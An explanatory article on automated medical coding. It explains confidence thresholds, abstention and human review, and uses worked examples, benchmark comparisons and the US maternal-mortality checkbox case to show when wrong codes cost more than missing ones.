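# Confidence thresholds and human review in automated medical coding

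## What medical coding is and what software does in it

Medical coding turns what clinicians write about a patient into standard codes, so that people who never met the patient can pay for the care, count it and study it. A coder reads the record of a hospital stay, decides which diagnoses and procedures should be coded under the official rules, and finds the code for each in a classification with tens of thousands of entries. Researchers have tried to automate coding since about 1970. Hospitals, statistics offices and cancer registries now leave some of the work to software, and in some places nobody looks at the codes before they are used.

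All such software makes mistakes. One way to limit the harm is to let the software abstain, which means it assigns a code only when its confidence is high enough and otherwise leaves the item blank or passes it to a human coder. Abstaining leaves some codes missing and takes up coders' time, so it is worthwhile to the extent that wrong codes do more harm than missing ones.

### From a discharge note to codes

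Suppose a US hospital discharges a patient with this (invented) summary:

> Woman, 74, admitted with breathlessness and swollen legs. Weak left ventricle on echocardiogram. Acute systolic heart failure, good response to furosemide. Pneumonia ruled out on chest X-ray. High blood pressure. Type 2 diabetes, on metformin. Breast cancer 2015, treated, no recurrence.

A coder would probably assign five diagnosis codes: I11.0 (hypertensive heart disease with heart failure), I50.21 (acute systolic heart failure), E11.9 (type 2 diabetes without complications), Z79.84 (long-term use of oral diabetes drugs) and Z85.3 (personal history of breast cancer). Looking up the doctor's phrases one by one would not produce that list. High blood pressure has its own code, I10, but under the US guidelines coders presume that it is a cause of the heart failure, so I11.0 replaces it and is listed first. The codes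 for breast cancer itself would record a current tumor, but the woman's cancer is gone, so the coder uses Z85.3. The pneumonia gets no code because the doctors ruled it out.

*Automated clinical coding* (Dong, Falis and colleagues, 2022) divides British clinical coding into four steps: analyse, locate, assign and verify. A coder in Scotland's public health service codes about 60 cases a day, spending seven to eight minutes on each. There is usually still a backlog, which can run to months.

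The codes in the example come from ICD-10-CM, the US "clinical modification" of the tenth revision of the International Classification of Diseases. The World Health Organization publishes the parent version, ICD-10, which countries use for causes of death and British hospitals also use for diagnoses. ICD-10-CM is much more detailed, with about 72,000 codes valid for billing, according to *Toward Reliable Clinical Coding with Language Models* (Yuan, Strong and colleagues, 2025). Procedures have separate lists. US hospitals code inpatient operations in ICD-10-PCS. Doctors, including whoever interpreted this patient's echocardiogram, bill for their services in CPT, a list that the American Medical Association revises every year. The 2027 edition adds 299 codes (Twenter, 2026, *AMA releases CPT 2027 code set with 299 new codes*), and past bills contain no examples of them for software to learn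 from.

Cancer registries need more detail about tumors than ICD-10 provides, so they use ICD-O-3, the third edition of the International Classification of Diseases for Oncology. It has one code for a tumor's site and another for its cell type and behavior. In 2015 a registry might have entered this patient's cancer as C50.4 (upper outer quadrant of the breast) with 8500/3 (invasive ductal carcinoma).

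Medical coding affects payment through diagnosis-related groups, or DRGs. *Aligning AI Research with the Needs of Clinical Coding Workflows* (Gan, Rybinski and colleagues, 2024) describes the US process. A coder assigns ICD codes from the full record, and the relevant codes are combined into a single DRG. Each DRG has a payment rate that reflects the average resources such patients need. The principal diagnosis, which is listed first, usually has the most influence.

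The insurer is the first to use the codes, but statistics offices also use them to count diseases. A researcher looking for every patient with heart failure searches for I50 and finds only the patients to whom coders assigned that code. The next doctor to treat this woman may see "breast cancer" or "history of breast cancer" in her file, depending on one code.

### From scores to codes

Much medical coding software works by scoring codes. PLM-ICD, a neural network from 2022 that researchers still use as a benchmark, takes a discharge summary and computes a confidence score between 0 and 1 for every code on its list. For each code, it gives the most weight to the parts of the text that seem relevant based on past records, then computes the score from the weighted text. Nearly all of the thousands of scores are close to zero. The threshold is the score below which the system does not assign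 a code on its own.

For the patient above, the top of the list might look like this: E11.9 at 0.94, I50.21 at 0.91, I11.0 at 0.62, I10 at 0.48, Z85.3 at 0.41, an active breast cancer code at 0.33, Z79.84 at 0.22, and pneumonia at 0.12. With a threshold of 0.5, the software assigns the first three codes, which are correct, but misses two other correct ones. A threshold of 0.3 adds the correct code for a history of breast cancer, Z85.3, but also adds two wrong codes, I10 and active breast cancer. No threshold would produce exactly the right set, because I10 scores higher than two of the correct codes.

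Gan and colleagues found that many studies set the cut-off at 0.5 without giving a reason. The better practice is to test several values on records not used in training and keep the one with the best overall result. Yock, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Agentic ICD Coding*, arrived at 0.45 for PLM-ICD that way. This is still a single cut-off for every code, regardless of how serious a mistake in that code would be, which Gan and colleagues consider a flaw. Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, write out a list of codes as text without a score for each one, so a confidence score has to come from somewhere else.

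In computer-assisted coding, the software only suggests codes, and a human coder accepts, changes or rejects them. A threshold there only determines how many suggestions the coder sees. In autocoding, the code goes into use without a person checking that item first. An autocoding system that can abstain either assigns a code, leaves the item uncoded, or sends it to a person. Researchers call the general method selective prediction.

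Gan and colleagues outline a mixed design for hospitals in which high-confidence codes are accepted without review and a coder checks only the doubtful ones. This may save less work than it seems to, because someone still has to read the note even if only one code out of five is in doubt.

### The usual measures, on ten records

Suppose ten records each need one code, for the principal diagnosis. The software proposes a code for each record and gives it a confidence score, and the threshold is 0.80.

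| Record | Score | Proposed code | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | right | coded |
| 2 | 0.96 | right | coded |
| 3 | 0.95 | right | coded |
| 4 | 0.93 | wrong | coded |
| 5 | 0.90 | right | coded |
| 6 | 0.88 | right | coded |
| 7 | 0.70 | right | abstained |
| 8 | 0.60 | wrong | abstained |
| 9 | 0.50 | right | abstained |
| 10 | 0.40 | wrong | abstained |

The software codes six of the ten itself, so its coverage is 60 percent. One of the six is wrong. That makes the selective risk, the error rate among the items the system codes itself, one in six, or 17 percent. Precision is the share of assigned codes that are right: five of six, or 83 percent. Recall is the share of right codes that the software assigned. There were ten to find and it found five, so recall is 50 percent. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the last two:

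F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall) = 2 × 5/6 × 1/2 ÷ (5/6 + 1/2) = 0.625

Without a threshold, the software codes all ten and gets seven right, so precision, recall and F1 are all 0.70. F1 rises even though the error rate among the codes in use also rises, from 17 to 30 percent, because F1 counts every blank against the software, including the blanks that kept a wrong code out. Picking the threshold with the best F1, which is the standard method in research, may therefore let many wrong codes through. In this example, a threshold of 0.95 would result in no errors, but coverage would be only 30 percent and F1 would fall to 0.46.

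Calibration is how closely a system's confidence scores match how often its codes are right. In a well-calibrated system, 90 percent of the codes scored 0.9 are right. The six coded records have an average score of 0.93, but only five of them (83 percent) are right. This suggests that the software is overconfident at the top of its range, though six records are too few to be sure. Below the threshold, the average score of 0.55 is close to the actual result, with half the codes right.

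### Human coders as the reference standard

Testers nearly always judge the codes in such a table against those that human coders assigned. This reference standard contains many errors. Dong and colleagues put the average accuracy of coding in the UK at about 83 percent, with studies ranging from 50 to 98 percent. The 83 percent figure is strictly a median, and it comes from a review of 32 British studies by Burns, Rigby and colleagues (2012), *Systematic review of discharge coding accuracy*. They also found that accuracy for the primary diagnosis rose from 73.8 to 96.0 percent after 2002, when the Payment by Results scheme tied hospitals' income to their codes. Some of the studies counted a code as accurate if its first three characters matched, while most required four.

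Getting a whole record right is harder than getting one code right. Gan and colleagues cite a British study in which coders got every code right in 54 percent of 50 hospital stays.

Some coding errors originate in the discharge summary. Azzeri, Wan Musaludin and colleagues (2026), in *Factors Affecting the Accuracy of Clinical Coding in the Casemix System*, had experts at a Malaysian teaching hospital recode the principal diagnosis in 445 records without seeing the original codes. The coders had it right in 76.4 percent of records. Their accuracy was 81 percent where the discharge summary stated a clear main diagnosis and about 40 percent where it did not. The coders' experience and education made no significant difference, but this finding is weak because only four coders did all the work. Software that codes from the same summaries also has to work with these gaps.

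Public research on automated coding relies heavily on MIMIC, a collection of anonymized records from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. The hospital's coders worked from the full record, but researchers who use the current version, MIMIC-IV, get the discharge summaries. *From Documents to Spans* (2026) argues that the available text therefore fails to support many of the codes, and that MIMIC-IV is unsuitable as a reliable benchmark. Dong and colleagues add that coders may have left out a significant number of diagnoses in the older MIMIC-III. A model can therefore lose points for missing a diagnosis that appears nowhere in its input, and also for finding one that the coders overlooked. To address these problems, Yuan and colleagues had two experts code every note, with arbitration where they differed, but their dataset contains only 207 notes.

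### Where automation stands in late 2026

Computer-assisted coding tools, which suggest codes for review, are already in widespread use in the United States, according to *Science & Tech Spotlight* (July 2026), a briefing from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit agency of Congress. The briefing also describes newer tools that may assign codes autonomously, which could make human coders faster or replace them. In a survey by the American Medical Association, the share of clinicians who use AI to help with documentation or coding rose from 21 percent in 2024 to 28 percent in 2026.

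GAO found few independent studies of accuracy. The only accuracy figure it gives comes from a developer, who reported more than 95 percent at a health system with five hospitals. The emergency departments there cut their yearly coding costs by over $1 million.

Vendors also sell autonomous coding for inpatient stays, which are usually more complex. Pennic (2026), in *AKASA Launches Autonomous Mid-Cycle AI for Inpatient Coding and CDI*, covered the October launch of one such product, which takes less than 90 seconds. That speed is not evidence that the codes are right. Insurers have started to complain. The Blue Cross Blue Shield Association estimates that hospitals' AI coding cost its plans an extra $942 million for similar care, according to Muoio (2026), in *Hospitals' use of AI coding tools cost BCBSA plans $942M more*. The association represents the companies that pay those bills, but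 even its vice president of clinical affairs allowed that "an element of correct coding" might explain part of the rise.

Published tests are more informative. In these tests, the length of the code list affects scores far more than the choice between the leading models. In *Can Post-Training Turn LLMs into Good Medical Coders?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared PLM-ICD with Qwen3-4B, a small open language model that they trained on coded records and then rewarded for getting sets of codes right. In *Beyond ICD Codes*, Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained the same Qwen model to produce identifiers that begin with the same symbols for related diseases, and translated these back into ICD codes. Both teams used MIMIC-IV. Micro-F1 pools all code assignments, so common codes dominate it. Macro-F1 averages the scores of individual codes, giving rare and common codes equal weight.

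| Codes in the test | System | Micro-F1 | Macro-F1 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 most frequent | PLM-ICD | 73.5 | 68.3 | Wang and colleagues |
| 50 most frequent | Qwen3-4B | 73.6 | 69.8 | Wang and colleagues |
| All with ten or more training cases | PLM-ICD | 59.6 | 23.7 | Wang and colleagues |
| All with ten or more training cases | Qwen3-4B | 58.6 | 20.6 | Wang and colleagues |
| All 16,155 | Qwen3-4B | 59.5 | 12.2 | Cheng and colleagues |

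The 50-code scores make every system look better than it is. Gan and colleagues found that the 50 most frequent codes make up 34 percent of code occurrences in MIMIC-III, and that no hospital stay had all its codes among them. On the full list, Cheng and colleagues report precision of 61 percent and recall of 58 percent for their best model, so about four in ten of the codes it assigns are wrong by the reference standard. The best systems of 2022 already had a micro-F1 of 58 to 60 on the older MIMIC-III. Some of that ceiling may come from the reference standard rather than the models. The reference standard is less likely to explain the low macro-F1, since most codes are rare and the models do badly on them.

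Larger language models with access to the official coding manuals do better on rare codes. Yock and colleagues drew 150 MIMIC-IV notes equally from three groups, defined by how rare each note's rarest code was. On rare codes, Claude Opus 4.6 had a micro-F1 of 0.56 when it followed a fixed sequence of look-up and checking steps, compared with 0.23 for PLM-ICD. On common codes, PLM-ICD was ahead, 0.66 to 0.61. With the fixed sequence, Opus 4.6 scored below 0.03 on injuries, which need separate codes for the injury, its cause and often the place where it happened. When it could choose its own searches, it scored 0.28 to 0.36 on injuries but fell to 0.35 on rare codes in general. Opus 4.6 is no longer a current model, and Yock and colleagues expect that newer releases may change the results.

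*Training a Large Language Model for Medical Coding* (2026) reports a higher figure, an F1 of 0.70 on exact ICD-10-CM codes, for a version of Llama 3-70B that scored 0.18 before it was trained on the task. The test notes were synthetic and probably have fewer gaps than real ones.

Many of the errors are near misses. Yuan and colleagues give the example of a model that outputs I11.0, heart disease with heart failure, when the right code is I11.9, the same disease without heart failure. A program that compares codes would treat this as a small error, but heart failure is why the woman in the example was in the hospital.

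The developer's 95 percent and the benchmarks' 60 percent do not necessarily contradict each other. MIMIC covers intensive-care and emergency inpatients, who often have many diagnoses at once, and Gan and colleagues consider outpatient visits better candidates for automation. But a model must first be trained on such visits. PLM-ICD, trained on inpatient records, scored an F1 of only 25 percent on Yuan and colleagues' outpatient notes. The two figures may also measure different things, since "accuracy" can refer to single codes or whole records. Software that codes the easy half of the records and passes the rest to people can be right 95 percent of the time on the records it codes, and GAO's note gives no figure for how many records the developer's software coded by itself.

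## Why a wrong code can cost more than a missing one

Software that is right on 95 percent of the records it codes is wrong on one in twenty, and the hospital's database doesn't show which ones are wrong. If the software had abstained on those records, a coder would know they still needed coding. Much of the case for abstention rests on this difference, which matters most for rare conditions. For some uses of the codes, however, missing codes do more harm than wrong ones.

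### What happens to a wrong code

The 74-year-old woman with heart failure, described earlier, was treated for breast cancer in 2015. If the software cannot tell whether the cancer is current and abstains, the hospital can list her record with the others that have open questions, pass the list to its coders and see how fast it is growing. If the software instead assigns the code for active breast cancer, routine checks for impossible codes will let it through, because the code is valid, it suits a patient of her age and sex, and the note contains the words "breast cancer". Someone would have to read the note again to find the mistake, and nobody has a reason to pick this note over any other.

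A death certificate has one underlying cause of death, so a blank there is obvious. A hospital stay has a list of diagnoses, so a missing code is easy to find only if the software flags it. A list of four codes looks as complete as a list of five. If the software drops the fifth code without flagging it because its score fell below the threshold, the omission is as hard to see as a wrong code. The argument for abstaining therefore applies to codes that the software withholds and marks as unresolved.

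Other people and systems copy the wrong code. The hospital puts it on a bill, where it may raise the payment and, in some circumstances, expose the hospital to penalties for false claims. It may also go on the patient's problem list, the running list of diagnoses in her electronic record. If the code is for cancer, the next doctor might suspect that her back pain comes from a spreading tumor and order scans. Cancer registries search hospital codes for new cases, so a registrar will open her file. Developers may later use her record to train coding software, which can learn the mistake. Even if the hospital corrects its own database, the copies stay wrong until someone corrects them too. GAO warns that inaccurate output from AI tools for notes and coding may harm patients and may lead insurers to overpay or underpay providers.

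Software also repeats its mistakes. A human coder who misunderstands a rule miscodes her own records, but her colleagues may not make the same mistake. A program that codes a history of cancer as current cancer will tend to do so wherever similar wording appears, at every hospital that uses it, and the number of cancer patients will appear to jump when a hospital installs it. Repeated errors are easier to correct once somebody notices the pattern, because a search can find most of the affected records and a single change can stop the error, whereas scattered human mistakes have to be found one at a time.

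Finally, a wrong code often takes the place of the right one. If a field holds only one code, as the underlying cause of death does, a wrong code adds a case to one disease's count and removes a case from another's, whereas a blank only removes a case.

### A rare code in 100,000 records

Suppose a hospital group has records for 100,000 patients, 50 of whom have a certain rare condition. The software correctly assigns the code to 48 of the 50, but also assigns it to 0.2 percent of the other patients, or about 200 people. Only 19 percent of the 248 patients with the code have the condition, and the group's count is about five times the true number.

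The general formula for the share of coded cases that are real (the precision) is:

precision = r × p ÷ (r × p + f × (1 − p))

Here p is the share of records with the condition, r is the recall, and f is the share of the other records that wrongly get the code. With p = 0.0005, r = 0.96 and f = 0.002, precision is 0.19. If the condition were a hundred times as common, with 5,000 patients, software with the same error rates would find 4,800 of them and add about 190 false cases, so 96 percent of the coded cases would be real.

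Overall accuracy does not reveal the problem. The software makes the right decision about this code in 99.8 percent of the records, but a program that never assigned the code would be right in 99.95 percent.

Suppose the software abstains when its confidence is low, withholding 90 percent of the false codes and 20 percent of the true ones.

| | Without abstention | With abstention |
|---|---|---|
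| Real cases coded | 48 | 38 |
| False cases coded | 200 | 20 |
| All coded cases | 248 | 58 |
| Share of coded cases that are real | 19% | 66% |
| Records flagged as unresolved | 0 | 190 |

The total of 58 is close to the true figure of 50 partly by luck, because the 20 false cases offset the 12 missing ones. A planner who needs only the total could use it, but a hospital could not use the codes to write to every patient with the condition, because a third of the letters would go to the wrong people.

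The other gain comes from the flagged records. At the Scottish pace of about 60 cases a day, a coder could review all 190 in a little over three days and would recover about ten real cases. Nobody will find the two cases that the software missed entirely, because their records are unmarked among almost 100,000 others.

When a condition is rare, wrong codes can also outnumber missing ones. At most 50 codes can be missing, even if the software finds no cases at all, while any of the other 99,950 records could receive a wrong code. To add no more false cases than the two real cases it misses, the software would need a false-positive rate of about 0.002 percent, one hundredth of the rate assumed here.

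Wrong codes can also mislead medical researchers by hiding a real link. If 40 percent of people with the condition smoked, compared with 20 percent of everyone else, about 24 percent of the 248 coded patients would smoke, because most of them don't have the condition. A researcher could easily conclude that smoking has little to do with the disease. Among the 58 patients left after abstention, the figure would be 33 percent. Losing ten real cases makes the study smaller, but if those ten are typical, it does not hide the link.

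### How the United States miscounted maternal deaths

A case close to this calculation occurred in US death statistics. No AI model was involved, but an automatic coding rule turned human errors into codes.

A maternal death is the death of a woman during pregnancy or within 42 days of its end, from a cause that the pregnancy brought about or made worse. Accidents and other incidental causes do not count. The National Center for Health Statistics (NCHS), the federal agency that compiles US death statistics, identifies these deaths from death certificates. For a long time it missed many of them, because the doctors, medical examiners and coroners who certify deaths often did not mention the pregnancy. Early studies found that as many as half of all maternal deaths could not be identified from the written causes, according to NCHS's *Frequently Asked Questions*. The 2003 revision of the standard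 certificate therefore added a checkbox to record whether the woman was pregnant when she died or had been in the past year. States adopted the new certificate one by one until 2017.

Under the coding rule, if the certifier ticked the checkbox for a pregnancy in the past year and the woman had died of natural causes, coders automatically gave the death a maternal or late maternal code, whether or not the disease was related to pregnancy (MacDorman, Thoma and Declercq, 2020, *Improving US maternal mortality reporting by analyzing literal text on death certificates*). Every maternal death also went through a final manual check for accurate coding (Our World in Data, 2024, *The rise in reported maternal mortality rates in the US*). That check could do little about a wrongly ticked box, because the staff had the same certificate and the maternal code was correct under the rule.

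Texas reported 38.4 maternal deaths per 100,000 live births for 2012, a high rate that made national news (The Texas Tribune, 2018). The figure later fell because Baeva, Saxton and colleagues re-examined the 147 deaths behind it in *Identifying Maternal Deaths in Texas Using an Enhanced Method, 2012* (2018). They first matched the death records to birth and fetal death records. For the 118 women without a match, they requested medical records and autopsy reports, which two epidemiologists read, and contacted certifiers where the records were not enough.

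| What the re-review found | Deaths |
|---|---|
| Recent pregnancy, confirmed by a birth or fetal death record | 23 |
| Pregnancy or recent pregnancy, confirmed from other records | 24 |
| No evidence of pregnancy | 74 |
| Death 43 or more days after the pregnancy | 11 |
| Too little information to decide | 15 |
| All deaths with a maternal code | 147 |

Baeva and colleagues then matched all other deaths of Texan women in 2012 to the birth records and found nine maternal deaths that the codes had missed. That made 56 in total, or 14.6 per 100,000 births.

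The original coding caught 47 of the 56 confirmed maternal deaths, a recall of 84 percent, and correctly excluded 99.0 percent of the women whose deaths were not confirmed as maternal. But the remaining 1 percent was 100 women, about twice the number of true cases it caught, so precision was only 32 percent. Precision was lowest for women of 35 and over, at 17 percent. The re-review cut their recorded maternal death rate from 157.0 to 32.2 per 100,000 births.

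The corrected figures have some uncertainty too, but not nearly enough to support the original figure. The precision of 32 percent counts the 15 undecided deaths as errors. If all of them were maternal, it would be 42 percent. Baeva and colleagues checked whether each woman had been pregnant, but apart from excluding car crashes from the matched deaths, they did not check whether the pregnancy contributed to her death. Some of the 56 may therefore not belong in the count. The researchers may also have missed women who died early in pregnancy and left no birth or fetal death record.

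The most likely cause was the layout of the drop-down list that certifiers used to choose the pregnancy status in the Texas electronic system. "Pregnant at the time of death" came directly below "not pregnant within the past year". Of the 74 women with no sign of pregnancy, 56 were recorded as pregnant at the time of death. The share of certificates that Texas received electronically had risen from 63 percent in 2010 to 91 percent in 2012, so many certifiers were new to the list. In a statement from the state health department (Texas DSHS, 2018), Baeva concluded that records of rare events such as maternal deaths need additional evidence.

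Errors of this kind can matter even when they are rare. Rossen, Womack and colleagues (2020), in *The Impact of the Pregnancy Checkbox and Misclassification on Maternal Mortality Trends*, examined death certificates for girls aged 10 and under and women aged 55 and over, who are very unlikely to have been pregnant. In the states with the most such errors, certifiers had ticked one of the pregnancy boxes on 0.05 to 0.34 percent of these certificates.

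Nationally, the checkbox tripled the count of maternal deaths. In *Evaluation of the pregnancy status checkbox on the identification of maternal deaths*, Hoyert, Uddin and Miniño (2020) recoded the deaths of 2015 and 2016 as if the box did not exist, and the count fell from 1,527 to 498. For women aged 40 to 54, it fell from 523 to 37. Some of the excluded deaths were real maternal deaths that certifiers had recorded only by ticking the box, so the true number probably lies between the two totals.

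Because states adopted the checkbox at different times, the separate jumps in their rates combined into a gradual national rise that looked like worsening care. Rossen and colleagues estimated that the checkbox added 9.6 deaths per 100,000 births on average, and that the rate would not have changed significantly between 1999 and 2017 if every state had used the box throughout, or if none had. They could not determine how much of the increase came from better detection and how much from false cases. NCHS published no official national rate between 2007 and 2018 because figures from states with and without the box were not comparable.

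The wrong codes also hid other causes of death. MacDorman and colleagues read the certifiers' text on the death certificates of 1,691 women whose deaths in 2016 and 2017 had a maternal code. They kept the maternal code only if the text mentioned pregnancy, which left 597 deaths. They reclassified 340 of the others as circulatory disease and 208 as cancer. They stress that a missing mention does not prove that a woman was not pregnant. But each of these women who was not pregnant had been missing from the circulatory disease or cancer statistics. They also found 18 maternal deaths that had received other codes.

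NCHS changed its rules starting with the 2018 data, as Hoyert and Miniño (2020) describe in *Maternal mortality in the United States*. Coders can now classify a death as maternal from the checkbox alone only if the woman was between 10 and 44. The upper limit used to be 54. For older women, the certifier must also have mentioned pregnancy or a related condition among the causes of death. When the checkbox is the only sign of pregnancy, coders now give a maternal code only to the underlying cause and code the other conditions on the certificate as usual. By this method, there were 658 maternal deaths in 2018, or 17.4 per 100,000 births.

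The age limit works much like a higher threshold for a group in which errors are common. Unlike with abstention, the death still gets a code, based on whatever cause the certifier wrote down, and nobody is alerted if the woman had in fact been pregnant.

A fixed rule could not catch the errors among younger women, and in 2023 NCHS began asking states to verify the checkbox. Every quarter, states now receive a list of doubtful records, which they check with the certifiers and against other records. About 26 percent of the records that states could verify in 2024 had a checkbox error, according to NCHS's *Maternal Mortality Data*. Many of these errors were on records for women 45 or older, where the 2018 rule would have prevented the wrong code anyway, but a substantial number were on records for younger women. *Maternal Mortality Rates in the United States, 2024* (Hoyert, 2026) gives the latest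 official figure, 649 deaths, or 17.9 per 100,000 births.

### Why known gaps are easier to correct

Because the 15 undecided deaths in Texas were a known gap, Baeva and colleagues could give a range for the rate without further information. It was 14.6 if none of the deaths was maternal and 18.6 if all of them were. The original 147 codes gave no such range because each looked final, and they produced a rate of 38.4, far above 18.6.

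Analysts can often further reduce the uncertainty from gaps by comparing each uncoded record with coded records of the same age group, hospital and length of stay, and assuming that the condition is equally common in both. This assumption holds when data are "missing at random", meaning that records with the same known features are equally likely to have a gap whether or not the patient has the condition. A safer way is to have coders resolve a random sample of the gaps.

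Correcting for wrong codes requires two numbers that the codes themselves do not contain. Rossen and colleagues used this formula, given here in terms of precision and recall:

corrected count = recorded count × precision ÷ recall

For Texas, the formula gives 147 × 0.320 ÷ 0.839 = 56, which necessarily matches the re-review because both values come from it. It is hard to know which values apply elsewhere. Rossen and colleagues cite a study of four states in which precision was 0.68 and recall 0.62. With those values, 1,000 recorded deaths would mean about 1,100 real ones, compared with about 380 using the Texas values. National values did not exist, so Rossen and colleagues called their corrections "largely exploratory".

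Better values require the kind of slow work that the Texas team did. They gathered records from October 2016 to July 2017 and published in 2018, six years after the deaths. One pair of values per state may not be enough either. In Texas, precision was 61 percent for women under 25 and 17 percent for women 35 and over, so a single correction would have left the younger group's rate too low and the older group's too high.

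Known gaps lose much of their advantage over wrong codes when they are concentrated in difficult cases, and a confidence threshold concentrates them there by design because the software leaves difficult records uncoded. The flagged records will therefore differ from the coded ones. In the rare-code example, 66 percent of the coded cases were real. An analyst who assumed the same rate among the 190 flagged records would add 125 cases, while one who assumed the average rate for all records, 50 in 100,000, would add none. The right number is about ten, but finding that out requires someone to read at least a sample of the flagged records.

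Hard records may also be more common among certain patients. *Maternal Mortality Underreporting in Brazil Due to Coding Errors (2010–2021)* looked at women whose death certificates indicated a pregnancy but whose deaths had no maternal code. Counting them raised Brazil's maternal mortality by about 16 percent. Socially vulnerable women and regions with weak surveillance accounted for a disproportionate share. The researchers could not check these deaths against medical records, so some may be false positives like those in Texas. The deaths also had other codes rather than blanks, but abstention could cause a similar undercount. If poorer hospitals write shorter notes, software will abstain more often on their patients, and any statistic that ignores the blanks will understate disease among them.

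### When missing codes do more harm

The checkbox was a response to missing codes, which were a serious problem. A country that overlooks half of its maternal deaths will not see why women are dying or which hospitals need help. Death records in many places still miss a large share of these deaths. *Incompleteness and misclassification of maternal death recording*, a systematic review, pooled four studies and put recall at 61 percent, with single studies ranging from 10 to 86 percent. Texas was also an extreme case. In the four-state study that Rossen and colleagues cite, recall was slightly lower than precision, so missed deaths somewhat outnumbered false ones. If the whole country resembled those four states, the official rate would have been slightly too low, despite the wrongly ticked boxes.

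Resolving doubtful cases also takes time. *Pregnancy-Related Deaths in the US, 2018-2022* notes that death-certificate statistics give rates more than 50 percent higher than a separate federal surveillance system does, but that the surveillance system and the state committees that review maternal deaths typically report late. A health department that has to respond to an outbreak this month may find a rough count now more useful than a precise one next year. A hospital cannot bill for a stay until it has a principal diagnosis, so a queue of unresolved records delays payment.

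A secondary diagnosis such as acute kidney failure can move a stay into a higher-paying DRG. If the software leaves it out without flagging the record, the hospital bills for a simpler patient than the one it treated. Insurers complain about added codes but have little reason to point out missing ones, so the hospital may never hear about the error. Missing secondary diagnoses also make a hospital's patients look healthier than they were, so its death rate can look worse after statisticians adjust for how ill the patients were on arrival.

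In patient care, whether a wrong code or a missing one does more harm depends on the disease. A false diagnosis of cancer can frighten the patient and lead to needless scans. But if heart failure is missing from a patient's problem list, another doctor may prescribe a common painkiller that causes fluid retention, and the patient may end up back in the hospital. Doctors who read the full notes can catch either mistake, but a missing entry is probably easier to overlook because nothing on the list prompts them to check.

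Missing codes are clearly worse than wrong ones in case-finding, which means searching a large set of records for possible cases that a person will then check. Cancer registries work this way. A registrar can dismiss a false alarm in a few minutes, but a cancer that the search misses may never reach the registry unless another hospital or laboratory reports it. Suppose the rare condition in the earlier example is a cancer. If registrars read all 248 records, they will register 48 of the 50 patients. If the software abstains on the doubtful records and nobody follows them up, registrars will read 58 records and register 38 patients. That saves 190 readings but loses ten patients, which is a serious loss for a registry. If the registry sends the doubtful records to its staff instead, it keeps those ten patients but saves no reading.

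The same code may serve several of these purposes, so a threshold that suits the billing office can be wrong for the registry. None of the studies above quantified the harm from both kinds of error, so the last column of the table is a judgment based on the examples.

| Use | Harm from a wrong code | Harm from a missing code | Which usually costs more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Billing | Overpayment, repayment, possible penalties | Late payment if flagged, lost payment if not | Wrong code, if the software flags its gaps; for the hospital's income, an unflagged gap can cost more |
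| Patient care | Needless tests or treatment, copied from record to record | A doctor overlooks a disease or a drug risk | Depends on the disease; missing code if it is dangerous and treatable |
| Registry counts and death statistics | Inflated counts of rare conditions, false trends, diluted research findings | Undercounts, possibly worse for some groups of patients | Wrong code for rare conditions, if staff can follow up the gaps |
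| Case-finding | Some minutes of a registrar's time | A patient who may never enter the registry | Missing code |

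## When to abstain: deriving the threshold from costs

An organization that can roughly quantify the harm from wrong and missing codes can calculate its threshold instead of picking a round number.

### The basic rule

Suppose the software proposes a code that is right with probability p. Let E be the average cost of a wrong code, including repayments and corrections. A review by a human coder costs R, and the coder gets the code wrong with probability h.

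If the software assigns the code itself, the expected cost is (1 − p) × E. If the coder decides, it is R + h × E, since the office pays for every review and still ends up with a wrong code now and then. Autocoding is cheaper when (1 − p) × E is less than R + h × E, which rearranges to:

autocode if p > 1 − h − R/E

Suppose a review costs $5, a wrong code costs $200 and the coder is wrong 3 percent of the time (all invented figures). The threshold is 1 − 0.03 − 5/200 = 0.945. A code with a 90 percent chance of being right costs $20 on average if the software assigns it and $11 if a coder reviews it. At 97 percent, autocoding costs $6 and review still costs $11. If a wrong code costs only $50, the threshold falls to 0.87.

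Even if reviews were free, the threshold would be 0.97, not 1, because the software only has to be right as often as the coder. For the same reason, raising E moves the threshold toward 0.97 but never past it. Where a wrong code would be disastrous, reviewing more carefully helps more than raising the threshold.

Some offices have nobody to review the doubtful items, which then stay uncoded. If a blank costs U, the rule becomes:

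autocode if p > 1 − U/E

With U at $20 and E at $200, the threshold is 0.90. If a blank costs as much as a wrong code, the threshold is zero and the software should always answer. An office that can choose between a review and a blank should pay for the review only if U exceeds R + h × E, which is $11 in the first example.

This version suits a field that needs exactly one code, such as the underlying cause of death. In a list of diagnoses, omitting a code without flagging it does harm only if the code was right. If missing a correct code costs M, the omission costs p × M on average, and the software should assign the code when p > E/(E + M). When the two mistakes cost the same, the threshold is 0.5, which Gan and colleagues found many studies using without giving a reason. In case-finding, a missed cancer might cost 50 times as much as a false alarm, which would put the threshold at about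 0.02.

The idea is older than automated medical coding. In *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, Chow (1957) wanted machines to read worn or badly printed characters. He weighted the consequences of each possible decision, including rejecting a character, and looked for the decisions with the lowest expected cost. *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* traces the cost-based model to a 1970 paper by Chow. In *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability*, Rabanser (2025) gives the modern form, in which a right answer costs nothing, a wrong one costs 1 and a rejection costs a fixed amount c. The machine should then accept its most likely answer if that answer's probability is above 1 − c. The rule for blanks is the same with c = U/E, and the rule for reviews is the same with c = h + R/E.

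### Risk and coverage

Lowering the threshold raises coverage and usually raises selective risk too. A risk–coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage, showing every trade-off available with a given system. Ran El-Yaniv and Yair Wiener set out the formal framework in a 2010 paper. The table gives seven points on such a curve for 1,000 invented records with one code each. The last two columns add the cost of the wrong codes to the cost of reviewing the remaining records, with R and h as before.

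| Threshold | Coverage | Selective risk | Error rate among the records added at this step | Total cost if E = $200 | Total cost if E = $50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review everything | 0% | – | – | $11,000 | $6,500 |
| 0.99 | 40% | 0.5% | 0.5% | $7,000 | $4,000 |
| 0.95 | 60% | 1.3% | 3% | $6,000 | $3,000 |
| 0.90 | 70% | 2.3% | 8% | $6,500 | $2,750 |
| 0.80 | 80% | 3.9% | 15% | $8,400 | $2,850 |
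| 0.50 | 90% | 7.3% | 35% | $14,300 | $3,950 |
| Code everything | 100% | 13.6% | 70% | $27,200 | $6,800 |

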